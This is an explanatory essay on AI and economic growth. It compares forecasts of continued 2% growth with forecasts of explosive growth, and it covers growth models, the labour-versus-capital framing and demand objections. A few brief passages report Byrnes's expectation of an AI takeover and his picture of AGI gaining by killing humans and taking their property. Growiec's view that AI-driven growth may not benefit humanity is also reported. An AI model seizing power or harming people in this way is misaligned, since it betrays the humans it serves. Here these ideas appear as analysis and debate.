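# Will AI Labour Transform the Economy Soon, or Continue Current Trends?

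## What the disagreement is about

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time, and the average rate stayed roughly the same. Economists, forecasters and AI researchers disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will fit the same pattern or lift growth far above anything on record.

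Stanford growth economist Charles Jones compared the two forecasts in a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. In one, AI agents take over most programming within a decade or so, then most other cognitive work, including the research that produces better chips, robots and medicines. Robots then move into physical work, and growth rises substantially over 25 years. In the other, which Jones labels "business as usual", AI is the latest in a line of great inventions and only keeps growth at 2% for a while longer. Earlier inventions may have done the same, and growth would have slowed without them.

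Forecasts range much more widely than this pair suggests, from a few hundredths of a percentage point of extra growth a year to a world economy that more than doubles every year.

### Terms

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year, and GDP growth is its yearly rise after inflation. In *Economics of AI*, an Epoch AI interview about growth theory, the Stanford economist Phil Trammell says that real GDP "is not a quantity". Cars and phone calls have no common physical unit, so statisticians combine the growth of each good, weighted by what people spend on it. This method works well from one year to the next, but less well for comparing economies that make very different things. The high forecasts require such a comparison, because they describe an economy full of goods that nobody makes today.

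Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not account for. Economists find its growth by subtraction:

TFP growth = output growth − (labour's share of income × growth of labour) − (capital's share of income × growth of capital)

If output grows by 2% while labour and capital each grow by 1%, total factor productivity (TFP) has grown by 1%. AI can raise output through labour, capital or TFP, and part of the disagreement is about whether a machine that works like an employee counts as labour or capital.

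Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can independently do the kinds of work capable adults do, including learning new jobs, doing research and running companies. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) uses the term this way in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, and counts the chips, electricity and remotely operated robots as part of AGI. A chatbot that helps a lawyer draft faster falls well short of this definition. Brain-like AGI is AGI whose algorithms share the main working principles of the human brain, whether engineers copied them from neuroscience or discovered them independently. Someone can expect today's language models to lead to AGI soon but think brain-like AGI is distant, or the reverse.

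AI labour is the work AI systems do in place of people, measured by what people would have produced. If a system reviews contracts that would have taken a hundred lawyers a year, it has done a hundred lawyer-years of AI labour, whatever the customer paid. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from first use to use throughout the economy. Explosive growth is economic growth at about ten times today's rate, and writers often set the threshold at 30% a year.

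### What a growth rate amounts to

Growth compounds, so a small difference in the growth rate leads to much higher or lower output over time. Output that grows at a yearly rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after 25 years, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.6 |
| 2.5% | 28 | 1.9 |
| 5% | 14 | 3.4 |
| 15% | 5 | 33 |
| 30% | 2.6 | about 700 |

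AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely, explosive growth is science fiction* quotes the economist Matt Clancy, who compared ten years of 20% growth to roughly 90 years of progress at the old rate of 2%. In 90 years, people went from covered wagons to rockets. Clancy doubted that growth models could be extrapolated so far outside experience.

Some forecasts also give a yearly rate while others give a total. Tyler Cowen, an economist and blogger, expects AI to raise annual growth from about 2% to about 2.5%, according to a description of his keynote in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist and Nobel laureate, told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, that AI would add about 0.55% to TFP. Cowen's half a percentage point is added every year, while Acemoglu's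 0.55% is the total for a decade, or roughly 0.05 points a year. After ten years, the economy Cowen expects would be 5% larger than it would have been without AI. Acemoglu puts the gain in GDP at 1 to 1.5%.

### Three questions in one

A growth forecast combines predictions of how capable AI will become and when, how AI of a given capability would affect output, and how fast firms would adopt it.

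*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic through its institute, presents a model that treats these as separate inputs: the share of tasks AI affects, how widely people use it on those tasks, and how much they gain from it on each. The paper runs the model to 2030 under three sets of assumptions. With modest inputs, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% above its path without AI. With larger inputs, it is 8.3% above. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP is 32% higher and the economy is growing at 15% a year. All three results come from the same equations, so they differ only because of the assumptions about AI. The paper assigns no probabilities to the scenarios. It also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030.

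The speed of adoption alone can explain much of the difference between forecasts. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimates that AI would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth if firms adopt it slowly, according to Conversable Economist's *AI and future growth* (2026). If AI spreads as fast as mobile phones did and its abilities also expand, the gain is up to 1.3 points. Because the high estimate assumes both faster adoption and expanded abilities, the gap between the estimates overstates the effect of adoption alone. For comparison, labour productivity in the G7 countries grew by 0.6% a year between 2014 and 2023.

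Even people who agreed on how capable AI will become and how widely it will be adopted could disagree about its effect on growth. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, reported in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. Spread over twenty years, that is about 0.9 percentage points of extra growth a year, a useful gain but far short of explosive growth. Byrnes gets a vastly higher figure by assuming an AGI that also operates robots and whose owners can manufacture more of it. Experts in general seem to be divided over the same question, since Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that they differ mainly over what highly capable AI would do to the economy and less over how fast it will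 come.

A forecast of 30% growth depends on encouraging answers to all three questions, so one discouraging answer is enough to support a forecast near 2%. But the answers are correlated, so multiplying three separate probabilities would not refute the high forecast. For example, firms adopt a tool faster when it saves them more. An AGI that can found and run companies could also compete with existing firms instead of waiting for them to reorganise.

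### Who holds which view

Acemoglu is the best-known voice for continuity. He estimates that firms will profitably automate only about 5% of tasks in the near term. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), the published version of his calculation, puts the TFP gain over ten years at no more than 0.66%. But he told Lichtenberg in June 2026 that really large gains would require "something close to AGI", which he doubts is near. Two months later, in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he praised AI's advances in coding and mathematical proof and rejected the idea that the models merely parrot text, but saw little evidence of wide use beyond coding. His low estimate is therefore a claim about capability and adoption over the next decade, and he has not forecast that AGI would leave growth at 2%.

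Cowen expects people and institutions to limit how quickly AI changes the economy. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) argues that much of the economy consists of inefficient, governmental or subsidised sectors, which will not adopt AI quickly or use it well. In Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023), he guessed that AI would add a quarter to half a percentage point to annual growth, and his estimate has hardly changed since, though AI systems have improved a great deal. He also argued in the 2023 post that more intelligence does not necessarily bring much faster growth, since American growth did not noticeably speed up when the development of Korea, China and India brought a huge number of capable minds into the world economy.

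On the other side, Byrnes argues that AGI would bring sustained world economic growth far above 100% a year. His forecast is conditional on free markets, the rule of law and no seizure of power by AI. He calls these assumptions highly dubious and mainly expects an AI takeover. He also rejects the idea that the dispute is really about dates. A reader of *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (Byrnes, 2025) suggested that economists simply doubt that superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) will arrive within a decade or so. Byrnes replied that people routinely worry about the climate of 2050 and 2100, and that anyone who truly expected superintelligence within fifty years would already treat it as central to their view of the world.

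Tom Davidson, and Ege Erdil with Tamay Besiroglu, are more cautious about the size of the effect. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) list work by all three among the papers that raise the possibility of explosive growth once AI automates the production of both goods and ideas. When Besiroglu debated Clancy in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, he specified that he meant AI able to perform "most or all tasks" that people now do, far beyond the language models of 2023. Jones and Tonetti's work shows that the difference between "most" and "all" is large.

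Anton Korinek, Trammell and Jones try to establish what conditions would lead to each outcome. Korinek and Trammell have surveyed how AI could fit into the standard theories of growth, including cases where growth becomes explosive. Jones thinks there is a real possibility that growth will accelerate, but he expects this to happen slowly because the tasks that machines still cannot do hold back everything else. He calls these tasks "weak links", while other writers call them "bottlenecks".

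Economists as a whole have become somewhat less sceptical that AI will transform the economy. *What will remain for people to do*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight Institute, cites a group of eminent researchers who wrote in 2017 that history books are usually a safer guide to the future than science fiction. Since then, economists have begun to write formal models of the transformation they used to dismiss.

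### Which trend to extrapolate

Both sides extrapolate from current trends, although people who expect transformation often complain that their opponents do nothing more. At least four different quantities could serve as the trend, and each leads to a different forecast.

If GDP keeps growing at 2% a year, the economy will be 1.6 times its present size in 25 years. This projection has the longest record behind it.

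Projecting AI capability gives a much stranger result. Forecasters often track the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. For example, a hypothetical horizon of one hour that doubles every six months would reach about a thousand hours, or half a working year, in five years. But a capability curve doesn't measure GDP, and the two have diverged before. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that an ordinary desktop computer holds about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s. Fifty years of 2% growth multiplies income by only about 2.7, so a forecast of the 2020 economy based on transistor counts would have been wildly wrong. Jones's explanation is that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.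 This is a good reason for caution about any tool that leaves such decisions to people, but a much weaker one for caution about AGI, which by definition could make them.

Revenue measures what customers pay, which makes it look like a compromise, but it cannot keep growing fast for long in an economy that grows slowly. If an industry's annual sales start at $50 billion and triple every year, they exceed $36 trillion after six years, more than the roughly $32 trillion that the whole United States will produce this year. Either the tripling stops or the economy is transformed, and the revenue curve alone doesn't show which will happen. Revenue can also badly understate how much work AI does if competition drives the price of that work towards the cost of the electricity.

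The share of firms using a technology cannot exceed 100%. Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up, then slows again, so a forecaster who extrapolates from the fast period will expect too much. Jones estimates that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and he notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the American military's 2005 race for driverless vehicles. Counting adopters also gives equal weight to a firm that uses AI to summarise emails and one that has handed its research over to AI.

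The paper by Jones and Tonetti shows most clearly how much the choice of trend matters, because it extrapolates two past trends with the same model. In the model, automation helps produce new ideas, and new ideas lead to more automation. When they fit it to American private business since 1950 and run it forward, growth rises slowly to 2.5% by 2075. When they fit it to the computer sector, where automation has been unusually fast, and assume the whole economy behaves the same way, growth accelerates until incomes become infinite around 2060. Real incomes can't become infinite, so the date marks the point at which the last weak links disappear and the equations stop describing a real economy. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary.

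Some forecasters expect faster growth than even Jones's fastest scenario, in which growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts at least 30% by then, mainly on the view that automation will come earlier. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) starts from the slow scenario in an earlier version of Jones's paper, where output is only 4% higher by 2040, and attributes the disagreement between economists and AI companies largely to how seriously each takes bottlenecks.

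Current data cannot show which trend is the right one. AI use has grown rapidly, but its effects on the American labour market as a whole have stayed muted. Korinek and colleagues point out that this is equally consistent with a modest change that will stay modest and with the start of an extreme one. Almost all of the divergence between their scenarios comes after 2027.

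## Whether AI workers count as labour or as machinery

Present data fit both forecasts, so much of the argument is about economic principle. Economists usually divide the inputs to production into labour and capital. Labour means people, whose numbers grow slowly and who look for other work when a job disappears. Capital means buildings, machines and software. Firms can add capital as fast as they can pay for it, but it is mostly useless without people. AGI would fit both descriptions, since it would do an employee's work and be manufactured.

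### Three principles that cannot all hold

Byrnes built an argument on this overlap in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (January 2025). He takes three principles with long historical support and argues that at least one must fail once AGI exists, which he calls a trilemma.

The principle about workers is that a larger workforce does not reduce the value of labour in the long run. Wages may dip when the population rises, but the newcomers also start businesses and buy things, and employers find new uses for their labour. Economists use the term "lump of labour fallacy" for the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to share out.

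The principle about products is that manufactured goods eventually get cheaper when people want more of them. If demand for socks quadrupled overnight, socks would be expensive for weeks or months, until factories caught up. After that they would cost about what they do now, or less, because manufacturers save money through scale, research and practice. Economists call this fall in unit cost an experience curve.

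The principle about growth is that the world economy does not grow by 100% a year or anything close to it.

Byrnes then asks what would happen to the price of the chips, electricity and robots that make up an AGI. If AGIs are like workers, the price stays high, because they keep finding valuable things to do however many there are. People would also keep well-paid work, just as less skilled workers find jobs today alongside more skilled ones. If AGIs are like socks, the price falls towards the cost of making and running them. Byrnes guesses that this cost would be well under $0.10 an hour, based on how much calculation a human brain does, and a person competing at that rate could not earn enough to eat.

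The actual price would depend on whether supply or demand was growing faster. When the price is well above cost, manufacturers profit by making more AGIs. When it is low, anyone with a use for cheap skilled labour profits by starting new projects. Either way, someone has a reason to expand, and Byrnes sees no natural stopping point before factories and solar cells cover the Earth. That expansion implies growth far above 100% a year, so he gives up the principle about growth. Anyone who wants to keep it has to explain which of the other two principles fails.

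Some readers of the post replied that calling a price "high" or "low" means nothing without a unit. A chip's price could fall as a share of the whole economy and still match the value of the work the chip does. This removes the contradiction about prices, but only if the economy becomes much larger, which is what Byrnes set out to show.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers makes the argument easier to check. In year 1, a machine worker costs $40,000 a year to build and run, and employers have a million jobs in which one would earn them at least that much. The demand curve shows how many jobs are worth filling at lower prices, which is two million at $20,000 and four million at $10,000. Manufacturers halve the cost every year, which shifts the supply curve, and competition keeps the price close to cost.

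| Year | Cost of a machine worker | Number employed if demand stays fixed | Number employed if their output adds to demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40,000 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 2 | $20,000 | 2 million | 2 million |
| 3 | $10,000 | 4 million | 8 million |
| 4 | $5,000 | 8 million | 64 million |

If the demand curve is fixed, employers never spend more than $40 billion on machine workers, even though their number doubles each year, because each new batch does less valuable work than the last. Byrnes gives hammers as an example of a good with a fixed demand curve. If a trillion of them appeared in a town, people would have to find somewhere to dump them.

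In the last column, demand for workers also grows. The machine workers start companies and design products that require more work, so each one employed in a given year leads to one new job worth $40,000 the next year. In year 3 there are therefore two million jobs worth $40,000 and eight million worth at least $10,000. If factories could supply only four million machine workers that year, employers would bid the price up to $20,000, twice the cost, and the profit would pay for more factories.

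The number of machine workers would still double every year if costs stopped falling at $20,000, because each one would create jobs for two. But this result depends heavily on how many jobs the machine workers create. If costs stayed at $20,000 but quadrupling the number of machine workers only doubled the number of $40,000 jobs, the number of machine workers would level off at four million.

So the loop runs only if a vastly larger AI workforce keeps finding work of nearly the same value. Byrnes points out that humanity grew from a few thousand people to eight billion, with an $80 trillion economy, and has not run out of companies to found. This is good evidence that the amount of useful work is not fixed, but weaker evidence about how quickly new work can be found, since people had many thousands of years to find it.

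Tom Cunningham, an economist who has worked at OpenAI, used to doubt that demand for artificial labour would be large enough. In his draft essay *Taking AGI Literally* (Cunningham 2026), he recalls arguing that the market for online labour shows roughly what artificial labour is worth, and that companies send only a small share of their work to cheap workers overseas. He now attributes that small share to the quality of the labour on offer, since plenty of people do highly paid jobs entirely over the internet.

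Even if the loop runs, the principle about workers may not protect people. One commenter on Byrnes's post imagined an economy with a hundred times as many AIs as humans, in which unemployment is only 1% and every human is unemployed. Byrnes agreed and compared people in such an economy to a moody seven-year-old, whom no chief executive would hire over another copy of a superintelligent AI.

### Four complaints about economics training

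In August 2025 Byrnes used the trilemma to criticise how economists learn to think. *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* began as a post on X for a general audience, and he later admitted he had overdone the sarcasm.

His first complaint is that the words "labour" and "capital" appear to separate people from things but also carry assumptions about how each behaves. Economists who hear that AGI is capital think of something like an injection-moulding machine, of which the world needs only so many. Cunningham instead puts AGI into a standard growth formula as labour, starting with 100 million human-equivalent AGIs in the United States and doubling their number every year. He writes in his draft that this alone would raise GDP by a third a year, though the formula gives 59% with the two-thirds labour share he assumes. Firms would then invest part of the extra output in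 more capital, and GDP would soon roughly double every year until land, energy or minerals ran short. If the same machines entered the formula as capital alongside a fixed number of human workers, each added machine would contribute less than the one before, because workers would become the scarce input.

Byrnes also objects to the usual assumption that markets settle into equilibrium. He imagines a factory that builds a copy of itself from common materials and sunlight, after which the two factories build two more. He writes that economics textbooks leave out such factories, though biology textbooks describe them. One example is a cyanobacterium, a microbe that lives on sunlight and can double in a day. This proves that such self-copying is physically possible, although a factory producing AI workers would also have to make advanced chips, which bacteria don't.

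Third, he criticises GDP growth as a measure of change. If a new technology is cheap while regulation keeps other sectors expensive, GDP may barely reflect it, however much life changes. This is a reasonable point about statistics, but it is in tension with his forecast of growth above 100% a year. If the world could become unrecognisable with little GDP growth, low growth would no longer be clear evidence against him.

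Byrnes's main complaint is that economics teaches people to expect trade. Students learn proofs that two parties gain by trading, but a party with enough power may gain more by killing the other and taking its property. Byrnes thinks of AGI as a new intelligent species that would eventually outnumber and outthink humans. People who have read about colonialism or watched films about robots ask what such a species would want and who would control the weapons. He says economists who classify AGI as capital stop asking these questions. This warning concerns who would receive the output and whether people would survive, so it doesn't strengthen the case for fast growth.

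### Whether economists overlook AGI or doubt it

The most common reply was that economists understand the argument but don't expect such machines soon. One commenter wrote that economists ignore the possibility of AI launching coups or founding companies because they don't expect AI to have those abilities. The commenter also quoted Cowen, who doesn't limit himself to the two categories and has described AI as partly more labour, partly more capital and partly higher productivity.

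Byrnes answered that he does not object to economists who say that AGI would have wild consequences but is far away. He objects to those who argue that such a technology must be impossible because economies never behave that way. He also criticises Acemoglu for assuming, without saying so, that no AI technique far beyond today's language models will appear within ten years, even though language models themselves are less than ten years old. He accepts that the assumption might be right, but thinks the paper should state it in its first sentence.

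A better test is to ask economists to suppose that the machines exist. Cunningham points to the survey by Karger and colleagues, in which experts considered a scenario where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. They expected growth through 2050 to be only about 1.5 percentage points higher than with slow AI progress. Doubt about when such AI will arrive can't explain that answer, because the scenario specified the date. But the answer doesn't prove a blind spot either, because the scenario covers only "most" tasks. An economist who believes in Jones's weak links could accept it and still forecast modest growth.

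Byrnes has less evidence that economics training is to blame. He relies on conversations with economists and their published work, and he concedes that computer scientists and neuroscientists often dismiss AGI too. jmh, a commenter on the post, argued that the fault Byrnes had shown lay with some economists rather than with economics itself.

### Other ways to divide the inputs

jmh also pointed out that economists already have a category between labour and machinery. "Human capital" means the skills people acquire through education and practice, which cost money to build up and later bring in income, much as a machine does. AGI might belong there. Byrnes replied that he was criticising economists' reflexes, whatever their formal models allow. The concept does blur the line, but it was made for skills that live in one person at a time. Training a second surgeon takes about as long as training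 the first, while a firm that owns one AI surgeon could copy it onto every suitable chip it can buy.

Jakub Growiec, an economist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, proposed a different division in the comments. He agreed with Byrnes about labour and capital and said that his colleagues tend to assume, without stating it, that AI will always be a tool in human hands. He would separate physical work from information processing, whether a person or a machine does it. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2023), in *Hardware and Software over the Course of Long-Run Growth*, start from the idea that all production is deliberate physical action, which takes energy and information:

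output = F(hardware, software)

hardware = human physical work and physical capital

software = human cognitive work and computer programs, including AI

Within hardware and within software, one part can replace another. A digger replaces people with shovels, and an AI accountant replaces a human one. But hardware and software are complements, so neither is any use without the other. Building a house, for example, takes both plans and the workers or machines to carry them out. *Hardware and Software* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2024), the later version of the framework, also counts computing power as hardware.

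In these terms, the steam engine added hardware, while people still supplied nearly all the software. An AI that does only desk work adds software, and output rises until machines, chips or manual workers run short. Byrnes includes the chips and robots in his definition of AGI, so it adds both hardware and software, and neither has to hold back the other. Much of the disagreement about AI "labour" may arise because some people picture a program while others picture a program with a robot factory.

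Redefining the inputs cannot show how fast hardware would accumulate or whether the outcome would be good. Growiec (2025) writes in *The Hardware-Software Framework* that he expects AI to be a powerful source of growth that most likely no longer benefits humanity, and that he is moving his research to AI's threat to human existence.

### What could stop the loop

One commenter defended the idea of equilibrium, arguing that a market is in equilibrium whenever supply matches demand at the current price, which can be true at every moment in a fast-growing economy. Byrnes uses the word more strictly, for a state that the market reaches and then stays in, as the sock market does. In the worked example above, the market clears in every year of the table but never reaches a lasting state, so it is in equilibrium only in the commenter's sense. Economists already have models of steady growth in which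 supply always meets demand. Neither definition settles whether the growth would be fast, which is the question that matters.

The same commenter's stronger objection was that making more of something sometimes raises its cost, because resources run short and large organisations lose time to meetings, management and bloat. Byrnes replied that bureaucracy limits the size of a firm but not the size of the industry. If one chip company grows too bureaucratic, several smaller ones can undercut it. That seems right, provided no single company controls a patent or process that everyone needs.

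His answer on scarce resources is less complete. He expects AGIs to redesign products around any component that runs short, and argues that AGI needs nothing rare, because nature builds brains out of sugar, water and oxygen. There is plenty of open land for solar cells, and permits are easy to get for a site that doesn't connect to the grid. Brains prove that intelligence can run on common materials, but nobody knows how to build an artificial brain that way. Moving the industry from silicon to something else would also require new designs, tools and factories, mostly one after another. The commenter made this point and added that the slowest input sets the pace, which shifts the debate from how much AGI people want to how quickly suppliers can expand.

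Byrnes accepts that the loop would take time and could not continue forever, but he still expects it to produce faster growth than any in economic history. Scarcity is a serious objection to how fast he expects growth to be, but a weaker objection to his claim that growth would accelerate. Even if supply shortages limited the economy to doubling every five years, it would grow by about 15% a year.

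### Who would buy the output

A commenter also questioned whether AIs could be customers, since people consume things for their own sake and it is unclear how an AI would. Byrnes replied that spending on ambitious projects can support an economy, just as spending on films and cars does. Jeff Bezos spends about $2 billion a year on his rocket company, and an AI could spend on cancer research or quantum computers because its programmers gave it that goal. The commenter objected that this works only while somebody expects a profit or chooses to spend their own money. Banks and bondholders would panic if every large company announced that it was putting all its funds into rockets.

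*Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* approaches the same question through definitions. Standard models treat humans as the only consumers, but if AIs owned property and had their own goals, their spending should probably count as consumption. Including it would raise measured demand but do little to help people with no income.

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the University of Chicago economist Alex Imas works out what it would take for weak demand to shrink the economy. The paper begins with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and no more. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines sit idle.

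The formal version turns on how much of each extra dollar people spend. Imas assumes that workers spend 90 cents and owners 20. Households also buy a baseline amount whatever their income, and firms produce only what people will buy:

GDP = baseline consumption ÷ (1 − average share of extra income spent)

Before AGI, workers receive 60% of income, and the average share of income spent is 0.62. With baseline consumption of 38, GDP is 38 ÷ 0.38 = 100. After AGI, workers receive 5% of income, the average share spent falls to 0.235, and baseline consumption rises to 40 because prices drop by 30%. GDP falls to 40 ÷ 0.765, or about 52, even though the economy could produce far more than before.

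This result depends less on the assumption that people want only a little more when prices fall than on the lack of investment. Even if baseline consumption rose by 43%, which is how much further a fixed sum goes after a 30% price cut, GDP would still drop to 71. Baseline consumption would have to double to keep GDP at 100. This version leaves out investment, so the owners' savings drop out of the economy. When Imas adds investment, output falls even further, to about 37, because interest rates hit a floor and firms see too few customers to justify building. To keep output at 100, the economy would have to invest more than half of what it produces, which he considers unrealistic unless profitable investments become much more plentiful.

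In Byrnes's scenario, machine workers earn more than they cost, so they are profitable investments, and building billions of them would absorb a great deal of saving. The demand objection and the trilemma therefore both depend on whether AGIs keep finding work that somebody will pay for.

Imas also discusses a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which the economy shrinks because owners save too little, rather than too much as in Imas's model. Benzell explains it in *Alex Imas*, a podcast interview that he hosted with Andrey Fradkin. Young people work and save for retirement, while old people own the capital and spend it before they die. Automation moves income from the young to the old, so society saves less and interest rates soar, whereas in Imas's model rates can't fall any further. The first generation enjoys the boom, but later ones inherit too little capital to use the new technology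 and end up poorer. Benzell took the idea from *The Caves of Steel*, Isaac Asimov's novel about a society that has robots but far too few.

Neither economist expects the economy to shrink. Imas calls the conditions too extreme, since owners would find new things to want, governments would respond, and wages are unlikely to collapse that far or that fast. A central bank could also act. Benzell admits that his trap would fail if even one patient institution, such as a university endowment, kept reinvesting at the high interest rates. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, Brian Albrecht argues more generally that markets usually dampen shocks, and that anyone who predicts a downward spiral has to explain why falling prices would not revive demand. He mentions growth as an exception, because more capital brings more output, more saving and then more capital.

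Imas still thinks that weak demand could push growth towards the low end of current forecasts, and that many people could be much worse off even while GDP rose. He suggests a sovereign wealth fund, which would give everyone a share of the income from capital, as Alaska's does with oil money. Benzell warns that a fund paying out only in retirement would change saving as well as spending, and might not solve the problem.

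Some people may also keep paying extra for human teachers, therapists or musicians. Cunningham argues that this would affect workers' share of the economy's income but would not stop the output of everything else from doubling. He doubts the preference is very strong, since people have spent two centuries replacing local tailors and musicians with factory-made clothes and recordings.

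## Growth models in which AI can do the work

How quickly machine workers could multiply depends on what they cost, how long they last and how much of their output goes into making more of them. Economists study this with growth models, most of which start from an equation like this one:

output = technology × capital^0.3 × labour^0.7

The exponents are roughly the shares of income that go to capital owners and to workers, and the technology term is TFP.

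Suppose a country doubles its machines and buildings but not its workforce. Output rises by only 23% (2^0.3), because two tractors are much less than twice as useful to one driver, but wear and tear doubles. If the country reinvests 20% of its output and 5% of its capital wears out each year, capital stops growing once it is worth four years of output, because all investment then goes to replacing what wears out. Reinvesting 40% would eventually make the economy about 35% larger, but growth would stop again.

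Real economies keep growing because technology improves. People do the research, and each discovery tends to be harder to make than the last, so steady progress requires more and more researchers. In this theory, which economists call semi-endogenous growth, population growth limits economic growth. Besiroglu pointed out in the Asterisk debate that biology keeps population growth to a few per cent a year.

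### When machines replace workers

If AI can do every job, factories can make labour too. Doubling the machines also doubles the workforce, so output doubles and the returns to investment no longer fall. Each year the economy adds machines worth the share of output it reinvests, and it loses some to wear and obsolescence. Dividing both by the value of the existing machines gives the growth rate:

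growth = (share of output reinvested × output per dollar of machines) − depreciation

Some invented numbers show how sensitive this is:

| Share reinvested | Yearly output per dollar of machines | Depreciation | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.50 | 20% | 5% |
| 100% | $0.50 | 20% | 30% |
| 50% | $1.00 | 20% | 30% |

In the last row, machines cost half as much, so each dollar buys twice as many. This has the same effect on growth as reinvesting everything, but it leaves people half of the output to consume. A single halving of the price raises the growth rate permanently. If the economy in the first row reinvested only 20% of its output, however, its machines would wear out faster than it replaced them, and it would shrink by 10% a year. Replacing workers therefore leads to fast growth only if the machines are cheap enough for what they produce.

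Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, estimated whether they would be. Their model keeps labour and ordinary capital separate but lets investment increase both. They calculate that growth exceeds 30% a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (share of output reinvested)^(10/7)

Erdil and Besiroglu took a middle estimate of the brain's computing speed, 10^15 FLOP per second, and priced the hardware needed to match it at about $15,000. At that cost, the economy has to reinvest only 20% of its output, a normal rate in Western countries. But if the brain's speed is 10^16 FLOP per second, also within the range of estimates, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy has to reinvest all of its output. They concede that explosive growth would then be unlikely at 2023 prices. They also note that hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years. At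 that rate, the $150,000 worker would cost $15,000 in a little over eight years.

These costs don't include the robot an AI would need to do physical work. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that industrial robots for jobs such as spot welding cost around $100,000 each, and they expect prices to fall as manufacturers gain experience. If every AI worker needed a robot at that price, the total cost per worker would be $115,000, and by their formula the economy would have to reinvest 83% of its output. The price of robots therefore matters at least as much as the price of computing for any forecast that includes physical work.

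Erdil and Besiroglu also take seriously the objection that existing products may not let people consume enough for explosive growth. Doubling the population can double output without making anyone richer, because the number of consumers doubles too. But if the statistics leave out what AIs consume, an economy with billions of AI workers grows explosively only if each human consumes vastly more. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that most countries' output would rise by orders of magnitude if everyone lived as the richest residents do, and that this requires no new technology. They accept, however, that explosive growth would be much harder to reach if AI did not also speed up research.

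### When research speeds up too

A larger economy can pay for more research, which AI could do, and the resulting technology can make the economy larger still. Erdil and Besiroglu describe this loop with two numbers. The first, β, is the percentage by which output rises when the economy has 1% more of everything it can manufacture. The second, λ/φ, is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when the economy does 1% more research. Here λ measures how much additional research adds to the pace of discovery, and φ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

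If output rises by 1%, the economy can afford 1% more machines and 1% more research, which together raise output by β + λ/φ per cent. Each round of growth is larger than the last, so growth accelerates, if

β + λ/φ > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu take a λ/φ of about 0.32 from a 2020 study of American productivity by Bloom and colleagues. In today's economy only capital can be manufactured, so β is about 0.3, λ/φ + β is about 0.62, and each round is smaller than the one before. If AI can do all the work, β rises to about 1 and the sum to about 1.32. Land and other inputs that nobody can manufacture would lower β, but they would have to account for about a third of production to prevent acceleration.

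Most of the earlier forecasts of explosive growth depend on the assumption that investment can produce a good substitute for labour. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Tom Davidson argued in 2021 that such a substitute would restore the accelerating growth of earlier centuries, when more output supported more people and more people had more ideas. He tentatively put the chance of growth above 30% this century at 30%, provided that sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Trammell and Korinek's survey, which Erdil and Besiroglu also summarise, includes models in which growth rises moderately, keeps rising without limit or takes output to infinity by a finite date. The outcome depends on how well machines can replace people in making goods and in research. In Robin Hanson's 2001 model, growth starts at 4.3% a year. Once machine intelligence is widespread, it rises to about the rate at which computing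 capacity improves, which he put at 40% a year.

These results are only as reliable as the estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues measured that rate in an economy with human researchers, and returns to research could fall as it advances. Erdil and Besiroglu still think it very unlikely that poor returns to research would prevent explosive growth, because their calculation about cheap AI workers assumes no technological progress.

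### How strong the feedback is now

AI companies already have a small version of this loop, because they use their models to help build better ones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out what it would take for progress to keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires that

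return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1

They measure the quality of algorithms by how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. Algorithms have improved about threefold a year by this measure, and research effort has also roughly tripled each year, so they set the return to research at 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Making algorithms about 2.7 times (e times) as efficient adds around 6.5 points to the index. The product exceeds 1 if each extra point raises research effort by more than about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5).

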